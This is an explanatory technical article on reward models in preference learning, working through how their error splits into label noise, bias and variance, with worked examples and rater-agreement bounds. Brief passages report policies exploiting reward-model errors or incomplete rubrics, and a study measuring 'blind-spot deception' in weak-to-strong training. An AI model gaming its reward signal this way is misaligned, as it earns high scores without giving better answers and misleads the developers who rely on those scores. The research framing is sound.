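# Bias, variance and label noise in reward models, and how separating them guides preference learning

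## Reward models and the targets their error is measured against

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers train it on a limited number of judgements about which of two responses is better, then use it to score responses that nobody has judged. They rely on these judgements because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The reward model is a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant.

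Reward models make mistakes for three reasons. Raters disagree about the same pair of responses, which is label noise. Training starts from a random point and uses a finite sample, so a second run gives a somewhat different model; that spread is variance. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging over all the models that training could have produced. The remedies differ, and a developer who buys more labels to reduce bias may see no improvement. All three terms depend on what the model's prediction is compared with, so that has to be chosen first.

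### Uses and current forms

A reward model guides a language model called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores, minus a penalty for moving far from its starting point. In best-of-n, the policy generates n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Developers also use reward models to filter data, keeping high-scoring responses as training examples. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe all three uses and the danger in each that a policy can reach a high score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

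The most common design, according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, is a language model with a small linear layer on top (a scalar head) that turns the model's last internal state into one number. A generative judge is a language model that writes out its assessment and ends with a grade or a verdict. Rubric-based scorers break quality into explicit criteria first. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum,

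$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $s$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. With weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.4 for clarity, a correct but half-clear answer gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

*CDRRM* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics, sorts competing reward models into these same three classes. This is better evidence of what researchers compare than of what large laboratories run. *OpenRubrics* (2025) presents rubrics as more consistent and transparent than a score alone. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, agrees that explicit criteria are easier to audit, but cites work in which policies exploited incomplete rubrics, so a higher rubric score did not mean a better answer.

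Lambert, citing papers from 2024 and 2025, reports that generative judges tend to trail scalar models on reward-model benchmarks. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a newer comparison, shows no such gap. Each scorer picked the best 30 percent of a pool of responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Random picking gives a mean rating of 2.83. The sets picked by six open reward models with trained scoring heads averaged 3.20 to 3.33, and those picked by two Claude models prompted as judges averaged 3.23 and 3.26. This is one dataset and a filtering task, so it does not settle how judges compare on benchmarks, but it gives little reason to dismiss them. The sources of error are still easiest to see in a scalar model trained on pairs.

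### One preference pair, from prompt to loss

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. Suppose a student asks how to pay for college. Response A covers scholarships and savings plans. Response B leads with the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A rater picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up a preference pair.

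The label records less than the rater could have reported. Some interfaces offer an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better", but Lambert notes that developers still reduce the answer to one bit before training. The label is also only a comparison, so the chosen response may still be bad. AI systems, rather than people, now supply many labels, though outsiders do not know what proportion they supply for the latest models.

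Now let a reward model score the two responses, 2.10 for A and 1.25 for B. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons, turns the difference between the scores into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$\hat p = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.10-1.25)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.85}} \approx 0.70.$$

So the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 0.70. The usual training loss, log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed label. The loss is −ln 0.70 ≈ 0.36 if the rater picks A and −ln 0.30 ≈ 1.20 if the rater picks B.

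Each label also pushes the difference between the scores up or down during training. A label for A pushes it up in proportion to $1-\hat p$, here 0.30, and a label for B pushes it down in proportion to $\hat p$, here 0.70. If 70 raters in 100 pick A, the pushes cancel, since 70 × 0.30 and 30 × 0.70 both equal 21. A model trained on yes-or-no labels therefore settles on a prediction of 0.70, provided it has enough labels and is flexible enough to fit them. The preference probability, written $p$, is the share of raters in some population who prefer A, and training with log loss moves the prediction towards it.

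Labels can vary even if each response has one fixed reward, and two papers explain this variation differently. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that yields the Bradley–Terry formula. Each rater adds a personal offset to the true utility of each response and always picks the response with the higher total, and the differences between offsets follow a standard logistic distribution across raters. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, instead treats the label as a weighted coin flip, with the rewards fixed. Both accounts give 0.70 for our pair, and a dataset with one label per pair is not enough to distinguish them. Their predictions differ if the same rater labels the pair twice. The first predicts the same answer both times, while the second, taken literally,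 gives a rater who chose A a 30 percent chance of choosing B the next time.

Bradley–Terry places almost no restriction on a single pair, because some score difference matches any probability strictly between 0 and 1. It does restrict the probabilities when pairs share a response. If A scores 0.85 higher than B, and B scores 0.85 higher than a third response C, then A must score 1.70 higher than C. This fixes the probability of preferring A to C at about 0.85, whether or not real raters behave that way.

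### The constant that comparisons leave free

Adding 5 to both scores gives 7.10 and 6.25. The difference is still 0.85, so the probability and the loss don't change. The same holds for any shift $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, so comparisons within a prompt can't distinguish $r(x,y)$ from $r(x,y)+C(x)$, even if $C$ takes a different value for every prompt. Rescaling the scores, however, does change the prediction. Doubling them raises the difference to 1.70 and the predicted probability from 0.70 to 0.85.

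Suppose a second training run gives A a score of −3.40 and B a score of −4.25. Both scores have moved by 5.5 points from the first run, but the difference between them is still 0.85, so the two models make the same prediction. Variance computed from the raw scores would wrongly show a large disagreement. Error therefore has to be measured on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, or on the probability computed from that difference.

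The free constant causes problems when combining reward models into an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the minimum or median of several scores is meaningless if each model has a different $C(x)$. They therefore add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. For our pair, this pulls the scores towards 0.425 and −0.425 without changing their difference of 0.85. *RewardUQ* includes the same kind of penalty in its ensemble training.

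After training, the constant does not affect best-of-n, which compares responses to the same prompt. It does not change the best policy in reinforcement learning either, because it adds the same amount to every policy's objective. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any monotonic transformation of the true reward would suffice. This is correct for best-of-n but less convincing for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, where the size of reward differences affects how far the best policy drifts.

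Data filtering is the exception because a filter compares responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by subtracting from each score the model's average score on separate reference responses to the same prompt. This left every within-prompt ranking unchanged, but the selected responses got worse for all six open reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 rating points. The three models trained on pairwise preferences lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, so the prompt-level part of their scores, which a pairwise loss leaves unconstrained, carried information about which prompts had good answers. This is presumably because one network scores all prompts, and what it learns about good answers to one carries over to others. But pairwise training doesn't guarantee that the prompt-level part is informative, and accuracy on pairs can't show whether it is. In the same work, models also trained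 to match each prompt's average rating selected better responses than models trained without this target, even where their within-prompt accuracy was slightly lower (0.753 against 0.761 for the larger size).

### Three targets for one prediction

The prediction of 0.70 for the admissions pair can be right or wrong in three senses. In the scenario from Siththaranjan and colleagues, preferences depend on income, and high-income students would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant. They suggest a customer base that is 80 percent high-income. This example uses 70 percent to match the numbers above and assumes that income determines every student's label. The reward model has no access to income.

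The first target is one rater's label, coded 1 for A and 0 for B. If a low-income student labels the pair 0, the prediction of 0.70 has an error of 0.70. If a high-income student labels it 1, the error is 0.30. The second target is the preference probability among customers, $p$. The prediction has no error against this target, because $p$ is also 0.70. When $p$ is the target, the low-income students' labels count as label noise, part of the spread of single labels around 0.70.

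The third target is the true quality of the responses, which in this example means how much they help the students who read them. Suppose that response A leaves a high-income student better off than B by 1 unit and a low-income student worse off by 10, because that student never finds out how to afford college. The average effect of showing A rather than B is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so B is the better response, but the reward model scores A higher. A million more labels from the same customers would only hold the prediction more firmly at 0.70. The disagreement that counted as noise when the target was the customers' preference probability becomes bias when the target is true quality, and the labels treated as noise were the ones that favored B.

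Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on uniformly sampled pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit, because Borda count gives a strong need the same weight as a mild taste.

Raters' preferences can also differ from true quality when the raters mostly agree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fluent wrong answers that raters prefer among common preference-data errors. If nearly all raters prefer such an answer, label noise is low but the error against true quality is large. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not cancel this systematic label error. Preference and quality are closest as targets where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, because developers can then pair a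 correct response with an incorrect one, as Lambert notes.

The preference probability depends on whose preferences are counted. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels express no preference, because people asked to judge will give an answer whether or not they hold a view. Using two datasets, they found that dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Dropping any raters would flip some close votes, so the first figure does not measure bad labels alone, but it does show how far the target can move with the choice of raters. They add that raters can be consistent and still judge different things, since one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

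A typical dataset has only one comparison per pair, so $p$ can't be read directly from it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several labels per comparison: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. In these datasets, the share of votes for each response gives a rough estimate of $p$.

### What training could have produced instead

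Bias and variance both refer to an average over hypothetical training runs, so it matters what can change from one run to the next. The preference pairs could differ, both in their prompts and in the responses a policy sampled for them. Different raters could label the pairs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also raises the possibility that the same rater labels differently as working conditions change. The order of the training data and the random initialization of the scalar head could differ too.

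The last two matter even on their own. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten scalar heads trained on identical data gave the same responses visibly different scores, though free constants may account for part of that spread. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report that retraining one configuration changed the order of 15 to 19 percent of within-prompt pairs, and free constants cannot affect that order.

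The pretraining seed is another source of randomness. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. Most developers start from a single pretrained model, so any error that comes from its pretraining recurs in every run and counts as bias. If they also varied the pretraining seed, part of that error would count as variance, and averaging several models would reduce it. Similarly, the quirks of a fixed panel of twenty raters are a bias relative to the wider population, but they become variance if each run recruits a new panel.

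## Deriving the split for preference predictions

In the admissions pair, response A has a preference probability of 0.70. Suppose a developer trains a reward model four times, each time on a fresh sample of preference pairs and with a new random seed, and the four models give A probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.70. To keep the arithmetic exact, we assume these are the only models training could have produced and that each is equally likely. Their expected error on the next label then splits into noise, bias and variance. The formula depends on the loss, and accuracy does not split into a sum of these three terms.

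### The Brier score

Let $y$ be the next rater's label (1 for A, 0 for B), $p$ the preference probability, and $\hat p$ the prediction of a model picked at random from the four. The Brier score is $(y-\hat p)^2$. To split it, insert $p$ between the label and the prediction:

$$(y-\hat p)^2=(y-p)^2+2(y-p)(p-\hat p)+(p-\hat p)^2.$$

We hold the model fixed and average over labels. The middle term disappears because $y-p$ is zero on average. The first term equals $(1-p)^2$ with probability $p$ and $p^2$ with probability $1-p$, which averages to $p(1-p)$. The last term doesn't involve the label.

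Now average over the models and repeat the step with their mean prediction, $\bar p$. Writing $p-\hat p$ as $(p-\bar p)+(\bar p-\hat p)$ and squaring gives another cross term, which also disappears because $\hat p$ averages to $\bar p$. The result is

$$\mathbb E(y-\hat p)^2=\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(p-\bar p)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E(\hat p-\bar p)^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

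This is the standard decomposition of squared error, applied to probabilities. In *Bias-variance decompositions*, Heskes (2025) credits Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat with introducing it to machine learning in 1992.

For the admissions pair, the noise is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The mean prediction is 0.65, so the squared bias is 0.05² = 0.0025. The four predictions lie 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05 from their mean, which gives a variance of 0.025 / 4 = 0.00625. The total is 0.21875. Scoring the models one at a time gives the same average:

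| Model | Prediction | Reward difference | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.201 | 0.2325 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.2200 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.099 | 0.2125 | 0.617 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.847 | 0.2100 | 0.611 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.638 | 0.21875 | 0.630 |

The fourth model predicts exactly 0.70 and still scores 0.21, the lowest possible expected score for this pair. Noise makes up 96 percent of the average score, and better training can remove at most the remaining 0.00875. Differences in score are small here, since a model that always predicts 0.50 scores 0.25.

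If the developer measures error against $p$ itself, the noise term drops out, leaving 0.00875, which could shrink to zero under the formula. So the 0.21 limits how well any model can predict single labels, but not how close training can get to 0.70. Noise in the training labels does shift the predictions from run to run, and that shift is included in the variance term.

Changing the target changes the bias term but not the variance. If careful experts would prefer A only 40 percent of the time, using their preference probability as the target gives a squared bias of (0.40 − 0.65)² = 0.0625. The variance is still 0.00625.

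The first cross term is zero only if the label is independent of the model. This fails for pairs in the training set, because a model trained on a label of 1 tends to predict a higher probability for that pair. The expected score is then lower by twice the covariance between label and prediction, so the loss on training pairs underestimates the loss on new pairs.

The split above is for a single pair, and each term for a dataset is the average of that term over its pairs. Biases in opposite directions don't cancel, because the bias is squared before averaging. If the mean prediction is 0.05 too low on one pair and 0.05 too high on another, the average squared bias is 0.0025.

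The variance also splits by source. Suppose that models 1 and 2 share one training sample and models 3 and 4 share another, so only the seed differs within each group. The groups average 0.575 and 0.725. The variance within groups is 0.000625 and the variance between them is 0.005625, which add up to 0.00625. Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, prove that a split of this kind also holds for log loss, and work out what happens if a developer can't vary one of the sources. A developer who has only one of the two samples can change the seed but not the data. On average over the two samples, that developer finds a variance of 0.000625 and a squared bias of 0.008125. The 0.005625 from the data has moved from variance to squared bias, and the total is the same.

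### Log loss and the average reward difference

Reward models usually train on log loss, which needs its own derivation. Heskes (1998), in *Bias-variance decompositions for likelihood-based estimators*, gave one for any loss that comes from a likelihood. With two outcomes and the Bradley–Terry model, a shorter route is available. Let $\hat d=r_A-r_B$ be a model's reward difference, so that $\hat p=\sigma(\hat d)$. Then

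$$-y\ln\hat p-(1-y)\ln(1-\hat p)=\ln(1+e^{\hat d})-y\,\hat d.$$

The label appears only in the last term, where it multiplies the reward difference. Averaging over labels and models therefore gives $\mathbb E\ln(1+e^{\hat d})-p\,\bar d$, where $\bar d$ is the mean reward difference. Adding and subtracting $\ln(1+e^{\bar d})$ produces two groups:

$$\big[\ln(1+e^{\bar d})-p\,\bar d\,\big]+\big[\mathbb E\ln(1+e^{\hat d})-\ln(1+e^{\bar d})\big].$$

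The first group is the expected log loss of a single model whose reward difference is $\bar d$. That model's prediction, $\tilde p=\sigma(\bar d)$, is the central prediction, which replaces the mean $\bar p$ used for the Brier score. The second group is the extra loss from the models' spread around $\bar d$. It doesn't contain $p$, so it doesn't depend on the labels.

The first group splits once more. A model that predicted $p$ exactly would have an expected loss of $H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is the entropy of the label. Predicting $\tilde p$ instead adds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $\tilde p$, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

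$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)=p\ln\frac{p}{\tilde p}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\tilde p}.$$

The second group turns out to be an average KL divergence too, from $\tilde p$ to each model's prediction. So the full split is

$$\mathbb E[\text{log loss}]=\underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

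For the admissions pair, the mean reward difference is 0.638, which gives a central prediction of about 0.654. The entropy is about 0.611, the bias term 0.005 and the variance term 0.014. They add up to 0.630, as in the table.

Heskes derived the same central prediction by looking for the distribution with the smallest average KL divergence to the trained models. This distribution is the normalized geometric mean of the models' probabilities. With two outcomes, taking that mean is equivalent to averaging the logits, $\ln(\hat p/(1-\hat p))$. Under Bradley–Terry, a logit is a reward difference, so the average logit is $\bar d$.

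Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.65, which is close to 0.654, but it makes the variance depend on the target $p$. If the bias is measured from 0.65, the loss left over for variance is about 0.013 when $p$ is 0.70, but for the same four models it would be 0.021 if $p$ were 0.30. With the average of the logits, the variance is 0.014 in both cases. Heskes objects to an earlier decomposition by Wolpert for the same reason.

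Averaging probabilities can also produce predictions that no single reward function could make under Bradley–Terry. Suppose one model gives responses A, B and C equal rewards, and another places A 4 points above B and B 4 points above C. The averaged probability is 0.74 for A over B and 0.74 for B over C. Under Bradley–Terry, these imply a probability of 0.89 for A over C, but the average is 0.75. Averaging reward differences avoids this inconsistency, because the average of several reward functions is itself a reward function. According to Gupta and colleagues, averaging log-probabilities keeps the log-loss bias of the ensemble's members, while averaging probabilities can change it.

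For small errors, the log-loss variance is roughly

$$\tfrac12\,\tilde p(1-\tilde p)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat d).$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(\hat d)$ is 0.125, and the approximation gives 0.014 again. The weight $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$ is 0.23 at a central prediction of 0.654 but 0.05 at 0.95, so the same spread in reward differences adds about a fifth as much log loss at 0.95. A low variance term on easy pairs is therefore weak evidence that the models give similar reward differences.

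The Brier and log-loss splits can also differ on whether bias or variance is larger. Suppose the true probability is 0.70, and three of the four models predict it exactly while the fourth predicts 0.999. The mean probability is 0.775, so the squared bias is 0.006 and the variance is 0.017. Bias is then a quarter of the removable Brier error. But the mean logit corresponds to a prediction of 0.91, because the overconfident model has a reward difference of 6.9 and the others only 0.85. The log-loss terms are 0.188 for bias and 0.178 for variance, so bias accounts for just over half of the removable log loss, even though it comes entirely from one bad run. It helps to look at the individual predictions before acting on the log-loss figure.

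### The family of losses that split this way

Both results are cases of one theorem about Bregman divergences. Take a strictly convex function $F$. The divergence from $x$ to $z$ is the height of $F$ at $x$ above the tangent line drawn at $z$:

$$D_F(x\,\|\,z)=F(x)-F(z)-F'(z)(x-z).$$

With $F(x)=x^2$, this is $(x-z)^2$, the squared error. With $F(x)=x\ln x+(1-x)\ln(1-x)$, it is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, which equals log loss when $x$ is a single label of 0 or 1.

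Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof for the whole family and says that the result was already known. The proof has the same two steps as the Brier derivation, first inserting the mean label between the label and the prediction, then inserting a central prediction between the mean label and the models. The central prediction $c$ has to satisfy

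$$F'(c)=\mathbb E\,F'(\hat p).$$

Both averages follow from this condition. For the Brier score, the function is $x^2$ and its derivative is $2x$, so we average probabilities. For log loss, the derivative is $\ln(x/(1-x))$, so we average logits. The centre of the labels is always their ordinary mean, $p$.

Heskes (2025) proves a converse for continuous, non-negative losses that are zero only when prediction and target coincide. Suppose the expected loss is the sum of a noise term that doesn't depend on the models, a variance term that doesn't depend on the labels, and a bias term equal to the loss between the centres of the labels and the predictions. Then the loss must be a Bregman divergence or a version of one produced by a change of variables. A developer who wants a clean split therefore has good reason to measure log loss or the Brier score, even if they publish accuracy.

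He also cautions that these losses are sensitive to outliers, as in the example with the 0.999 prediction. His other reservation, which he takes from Brown and Ali, is that the central prediction may be one that no single model of the given type can make. This problem is smaller for reward models that share a frozen language model and differ only in a linear scoring head, because the average of several linear heads is also a linear head.

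### Why accuracy has no such sum

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the rater chose the higher-scoring response. The matching loss, 0–1 loss, is 0 for a correct choice and 1 for a wrong one. All four models put A above B, so each is wrong exactly when the rater picks B, which happens 30 percent of the time. Neither the spread from 0.55 to 0.75 nor the bias adds to this error, since the average prediction of 0.65 is on the same side of one half as the true probability of 0.70, and so is every individual prediction.

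Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, defined the terms for 0–1 loss in the same way as for squared error and worked out how they combine. The main prediction is the choice that most models make. The bias $B$ is 0 if the main prediction is the response that most raters prefer and 1 if it isn't. The variance $V$ is the share of models that disagree with the main prediction, and the noise $N$ is the share of raters in the minority, here 0.30. The expected error is

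$$c_1N+B+c_2V.$$

The factor $c_1$ is the share of models that choose the majority's response minus the share that don't. The factor $c_2$ is +1 if the main prediction is right and −1 if it is wrong. For a pair with $p=0.70$ and four models, this gives:

| Models that choose A | Noise part, $c_1N$ | Bias, $B$ | Variance part, $c_2V$ | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
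| 3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0 | −0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

The typical model is wrong in both of the last two rows, and the group in which one model disagrees has the lower error, because a run that departs from a wrong majority is right. The noise part changes sign for a similar reason: a model on the wrong side agrees with the rater whenever the rater belongs to the minority. Even in the second row, where variance increases the error, the noise part falls by half, so the 0.25 from variance isn't added to the full 0.30.

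The same disagreement can raise the expected Brier score while lowering the expected 0–1 error. Suppose the four models predict probabilities of 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60 that A is preferred, so only one chooses A. Their expected Brier score is 0.281. If all four instead predicted the mean, 0.45, the score would improve to 0.273, but the expected 0–1 error would worsen from 0.60 to 0.70. A training change that makes runs more alike can therefore raise accuracy on pairs where the typical model is right and lower accuracy on pairs where the typical model is wrong, with little effect on overall accuracy.

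Other researchers have divided 0–1 loss differently. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, objected that an earlier proposal allowed negative variance, and offered a version that doesn't. Domingos answers that variance itself stays positive and only its effect on the error changes sign. Heskes had already argued in 1998 that no earlier proposal met all the requirements that squared error meets. Domingos's version seems the most useful for reward models because it shows the sign reversal. But a developer can't treat its terms as separate shares of the error and reduce them one at a time.

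### The tradeoff, and what became of it

The decomposition is algebra and holds for any set of models, while the "bias–variance tradeoff" is a claim about what happens as models become more flexible. Domingos gave the usual version in 2000, writing that more powerful learners reduce bias and increase variance, and that the best balance differs between applications. The reasoning is that a model with few adjustable parameters misses real patterns in every run, while a model with many also fits accidents of its particular sample, which change from run to run.

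Large neural networks don't reliably follow this pattern. Heskes (2025) cites Neal and colleagues (2018) and Belkin and colleagues (2019), who question it. Belkin's group described "double descent", in which test error rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit every training example, then falls again as the model grows further. Neal's group found networks in which bias and variance both fell as the layers became wider. A common explanation is that a very large network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find the smoother fits. Parameter count is also a poor guide to a model's flexibility. A sine wave with adjustable height and frequency has only two parameters, yet with a high enough frequency it can pass close to almost any set of points.

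Noise, bias and variance still add up to the expected Brier score or log loss at each model size, but developers can't infer one term from another. A developer who moves to a larger base model can't assume that the reward model's variance will rise or that it will fall. This work was mostly on image classifiers and small networks, so developers have to measure the direction for reward models.

### Two other quantities called variance

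Two papers from 2026 use similar formulas for something other than disagreement between training runs.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (*The Hot Mess of AI*, 2026) keep one model fixed and ask it the same question many times, usually at least 30. The answers differ because the model samples its words at random and, on some tasks, because the worked examples in the prompt also change. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. For multiple-choice questions they use the log-loss split above with the noise set to zero, because each question has a known correct answer. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance.

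The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, software repair and safety questionnaires. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were again more incoherent, at similar accuracy. This comparison rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may reason longer when it is already confused. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

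Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise while variance falls. If bias drops from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance from 0.05 to 0.03, error-incoherence rises from 33 to 60 percent. So the results for larger models aren't evidence for the classical bias-variance tradeoff. They also have little bearing on scalar reward models, which normally give the same response the same score every time, though a second training run may produce very different scores. A generative judge that samples its verdicts can vary both between samples and between training runs.

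Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, study strong models trained on labels from weaker ones. In their derivation, variance is the spread of rewards over different responses that the weak policy gives to one prompt. The true reward $r^*$ varies over the same responses, so the two quantities aren't independent and a covariance term remains:

$$\mathbb E(r^*-\hat r)^2=\text{bias}^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)+\mathrm{Var}(r^*)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r^*,\hat r).$$

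For a perfect reward model, the two variances and the covariance are all equal and the error is zero. This kind of variance can therefore be entirely desirable. A reward model without it would give every response to a prompt the same score, and best-of-n could not use the scores to choose between them.

For the experiments, they estimated these terms from confidence scores, which measure how strongly a model favours the preferred response of a pair. Across four training pipelines and two preference datasets, the strong model's variance was the term most closely associated with "blind-spot deception", their name for the share of the strong model's errors in which it is confidently wrong while the weak model is close to undecided. Covariance had a weaker association. Despite its name, the measure doesn't test for intent to mislead. The association with variance may partly follow from the definitions,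 because a model whose confidence scores all lie near one half has low variance and can't be confidently wrong.

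## Label noise and the floor it sets on measured accuracy

A reward model that predicts exactly 0.70 for the admissions pair still has an expected Brier score of 0.21 against the next rater's label. This is the noise floor, the lowest expected score that any model with the same inputs can reach. Developers seldom know $p$ for each pair, so they usually estimate the floor from how often two raters agree. The agreement rate determines the floor exactly for the Brier score but gives only a range for accuracy.

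### No predictor beats the floor

Let $x$ be everything the model sees, here the prompt and the two responses, and let $p$ be the chance that a rater from the chosen population prefers A given $x$. The model returns a prediction $q$. It can use $x$, the training data and random numbers in any way, as long as it has no access to the new label. For any such $q$, the Brier derivation gives

$$\mathbb E(y-q)^2=p(1-p)+(p-q)^2.$$

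A square is never negative, so the expected score is at least $p(1-p)$, with equality only when $q=p$. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (Yang, 2026) gives the same proof for predictions of human responses in general.

For log loss, the expected loss is $H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the floor is the entropy $H(p)$. For accuracy, suppose the model picks A with probability $w$. It then matches the rater with probability $wp+(1-w)(1-p)$. This is a weighted average of $p$ and $1-p$, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) states that, for any number of labels, the lowest possible error rate is one minus the probability of the most common label.

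| Measure | Limit | $p=0.50$ | $p=0.70$ | $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest Brier score | $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.048 |
| Lowest log loss | $H(p)$ | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.199 |
| Highest accuracy | $\max(p,1-p)$ | 50% | 70% | 95% |

Each limit holds on every pair, so it also holds on average over a dataset. Because the limits apply to expected error, a model can still beat them by luck on a small test set, or by having seen the test labels in training. The accuracy limit is by far the easiest to reach, since any prediction above 0.50 gets the full 70 percent on the admissions pair.

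### From agreement to the floor

Suppose two raters, drawn independently from the same population, label the same pair and ties are not allowed. They agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$ and disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the Brier floor. The same relation holds for averages over a dataset, so if raters agree 73 percent of the time, the Brier floor is half of 0.27, or 0.135.

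The accuracy limit also depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. Let $u=|2p-1|$ be the majority's margin on a pair, which is 0.4 for a 70–30 split, 0 for an even split and 1 if raters are unanimous. The best possible accuracy on that pair is $(1+u)/2$, and the agreement is $(1+u^2)/2$. Write $a$ for the average agreement, so that the average of $u^2$ is $2a-1$. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the average margin is at least $2a-1$. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the average margin is at most $\sqrt{2a-1}$. This gives

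$$a\;\le\;\text{best possible accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

When two raters agree on 73 percent of pairs, the best accuracy a model can reach against a single rater's labels is between 73 and about 84 percent. The lower end requires raters to be unanimous on 46 percent of pairs and evenly split on the other 54 percent. Any choice on an evenly split pair matches half the raters, so the best accuracy is 46 + 27 = 73 percent. The upper end requires every pair to split about 84–16. A model that always picks the majority's side then matches 84 percent of raters, while two raters match each other only 73 percent of the time because either may be in the minority.

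The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. But when accuracy is measured against single labels, the upper bound can be higher than the agreement rate, though not lower. A reward model with 76 percent accuracy on labels from raters who agree 73 percent of the time therefore hasn't passed any limit, and may still have 8 points to gain.

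The agreement rate also limits the log-loss floor to a range. With 73 percent agreement, the floor is 0.374 if the pairs are either unanimous or evenly split, and 0.441 if they all split 84–16. The 84–16 dataset has the higher log-loss floor even though it allows a model to reach higher accuracy.

A third rater doesn't help to distinguish these cases. Three raters all agree with probability $1-3p(1-p)$, so their overall rate of agreement depends only on the average of $p(1-p)$, as before, and is 59.5 percent in both cases. A fourth rater does help, because four raters would split two against two on about 20 percent of pairs in the first case and on 11 percent in the second.

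### Measured agreement

Early RLHF papers reported agreement in the range this example uses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, found about 73 percent agreement among the people who labelled the training data and about 77 percent in a separate group. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found only about 63 percent between Anthropic researchers and the company's crowdworkers, whom they had not screened for agreement and had let interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. The bounds above don't apply to the 63 percent, because researchers and crowdworkers are two populations whose values of $p$ may differ.

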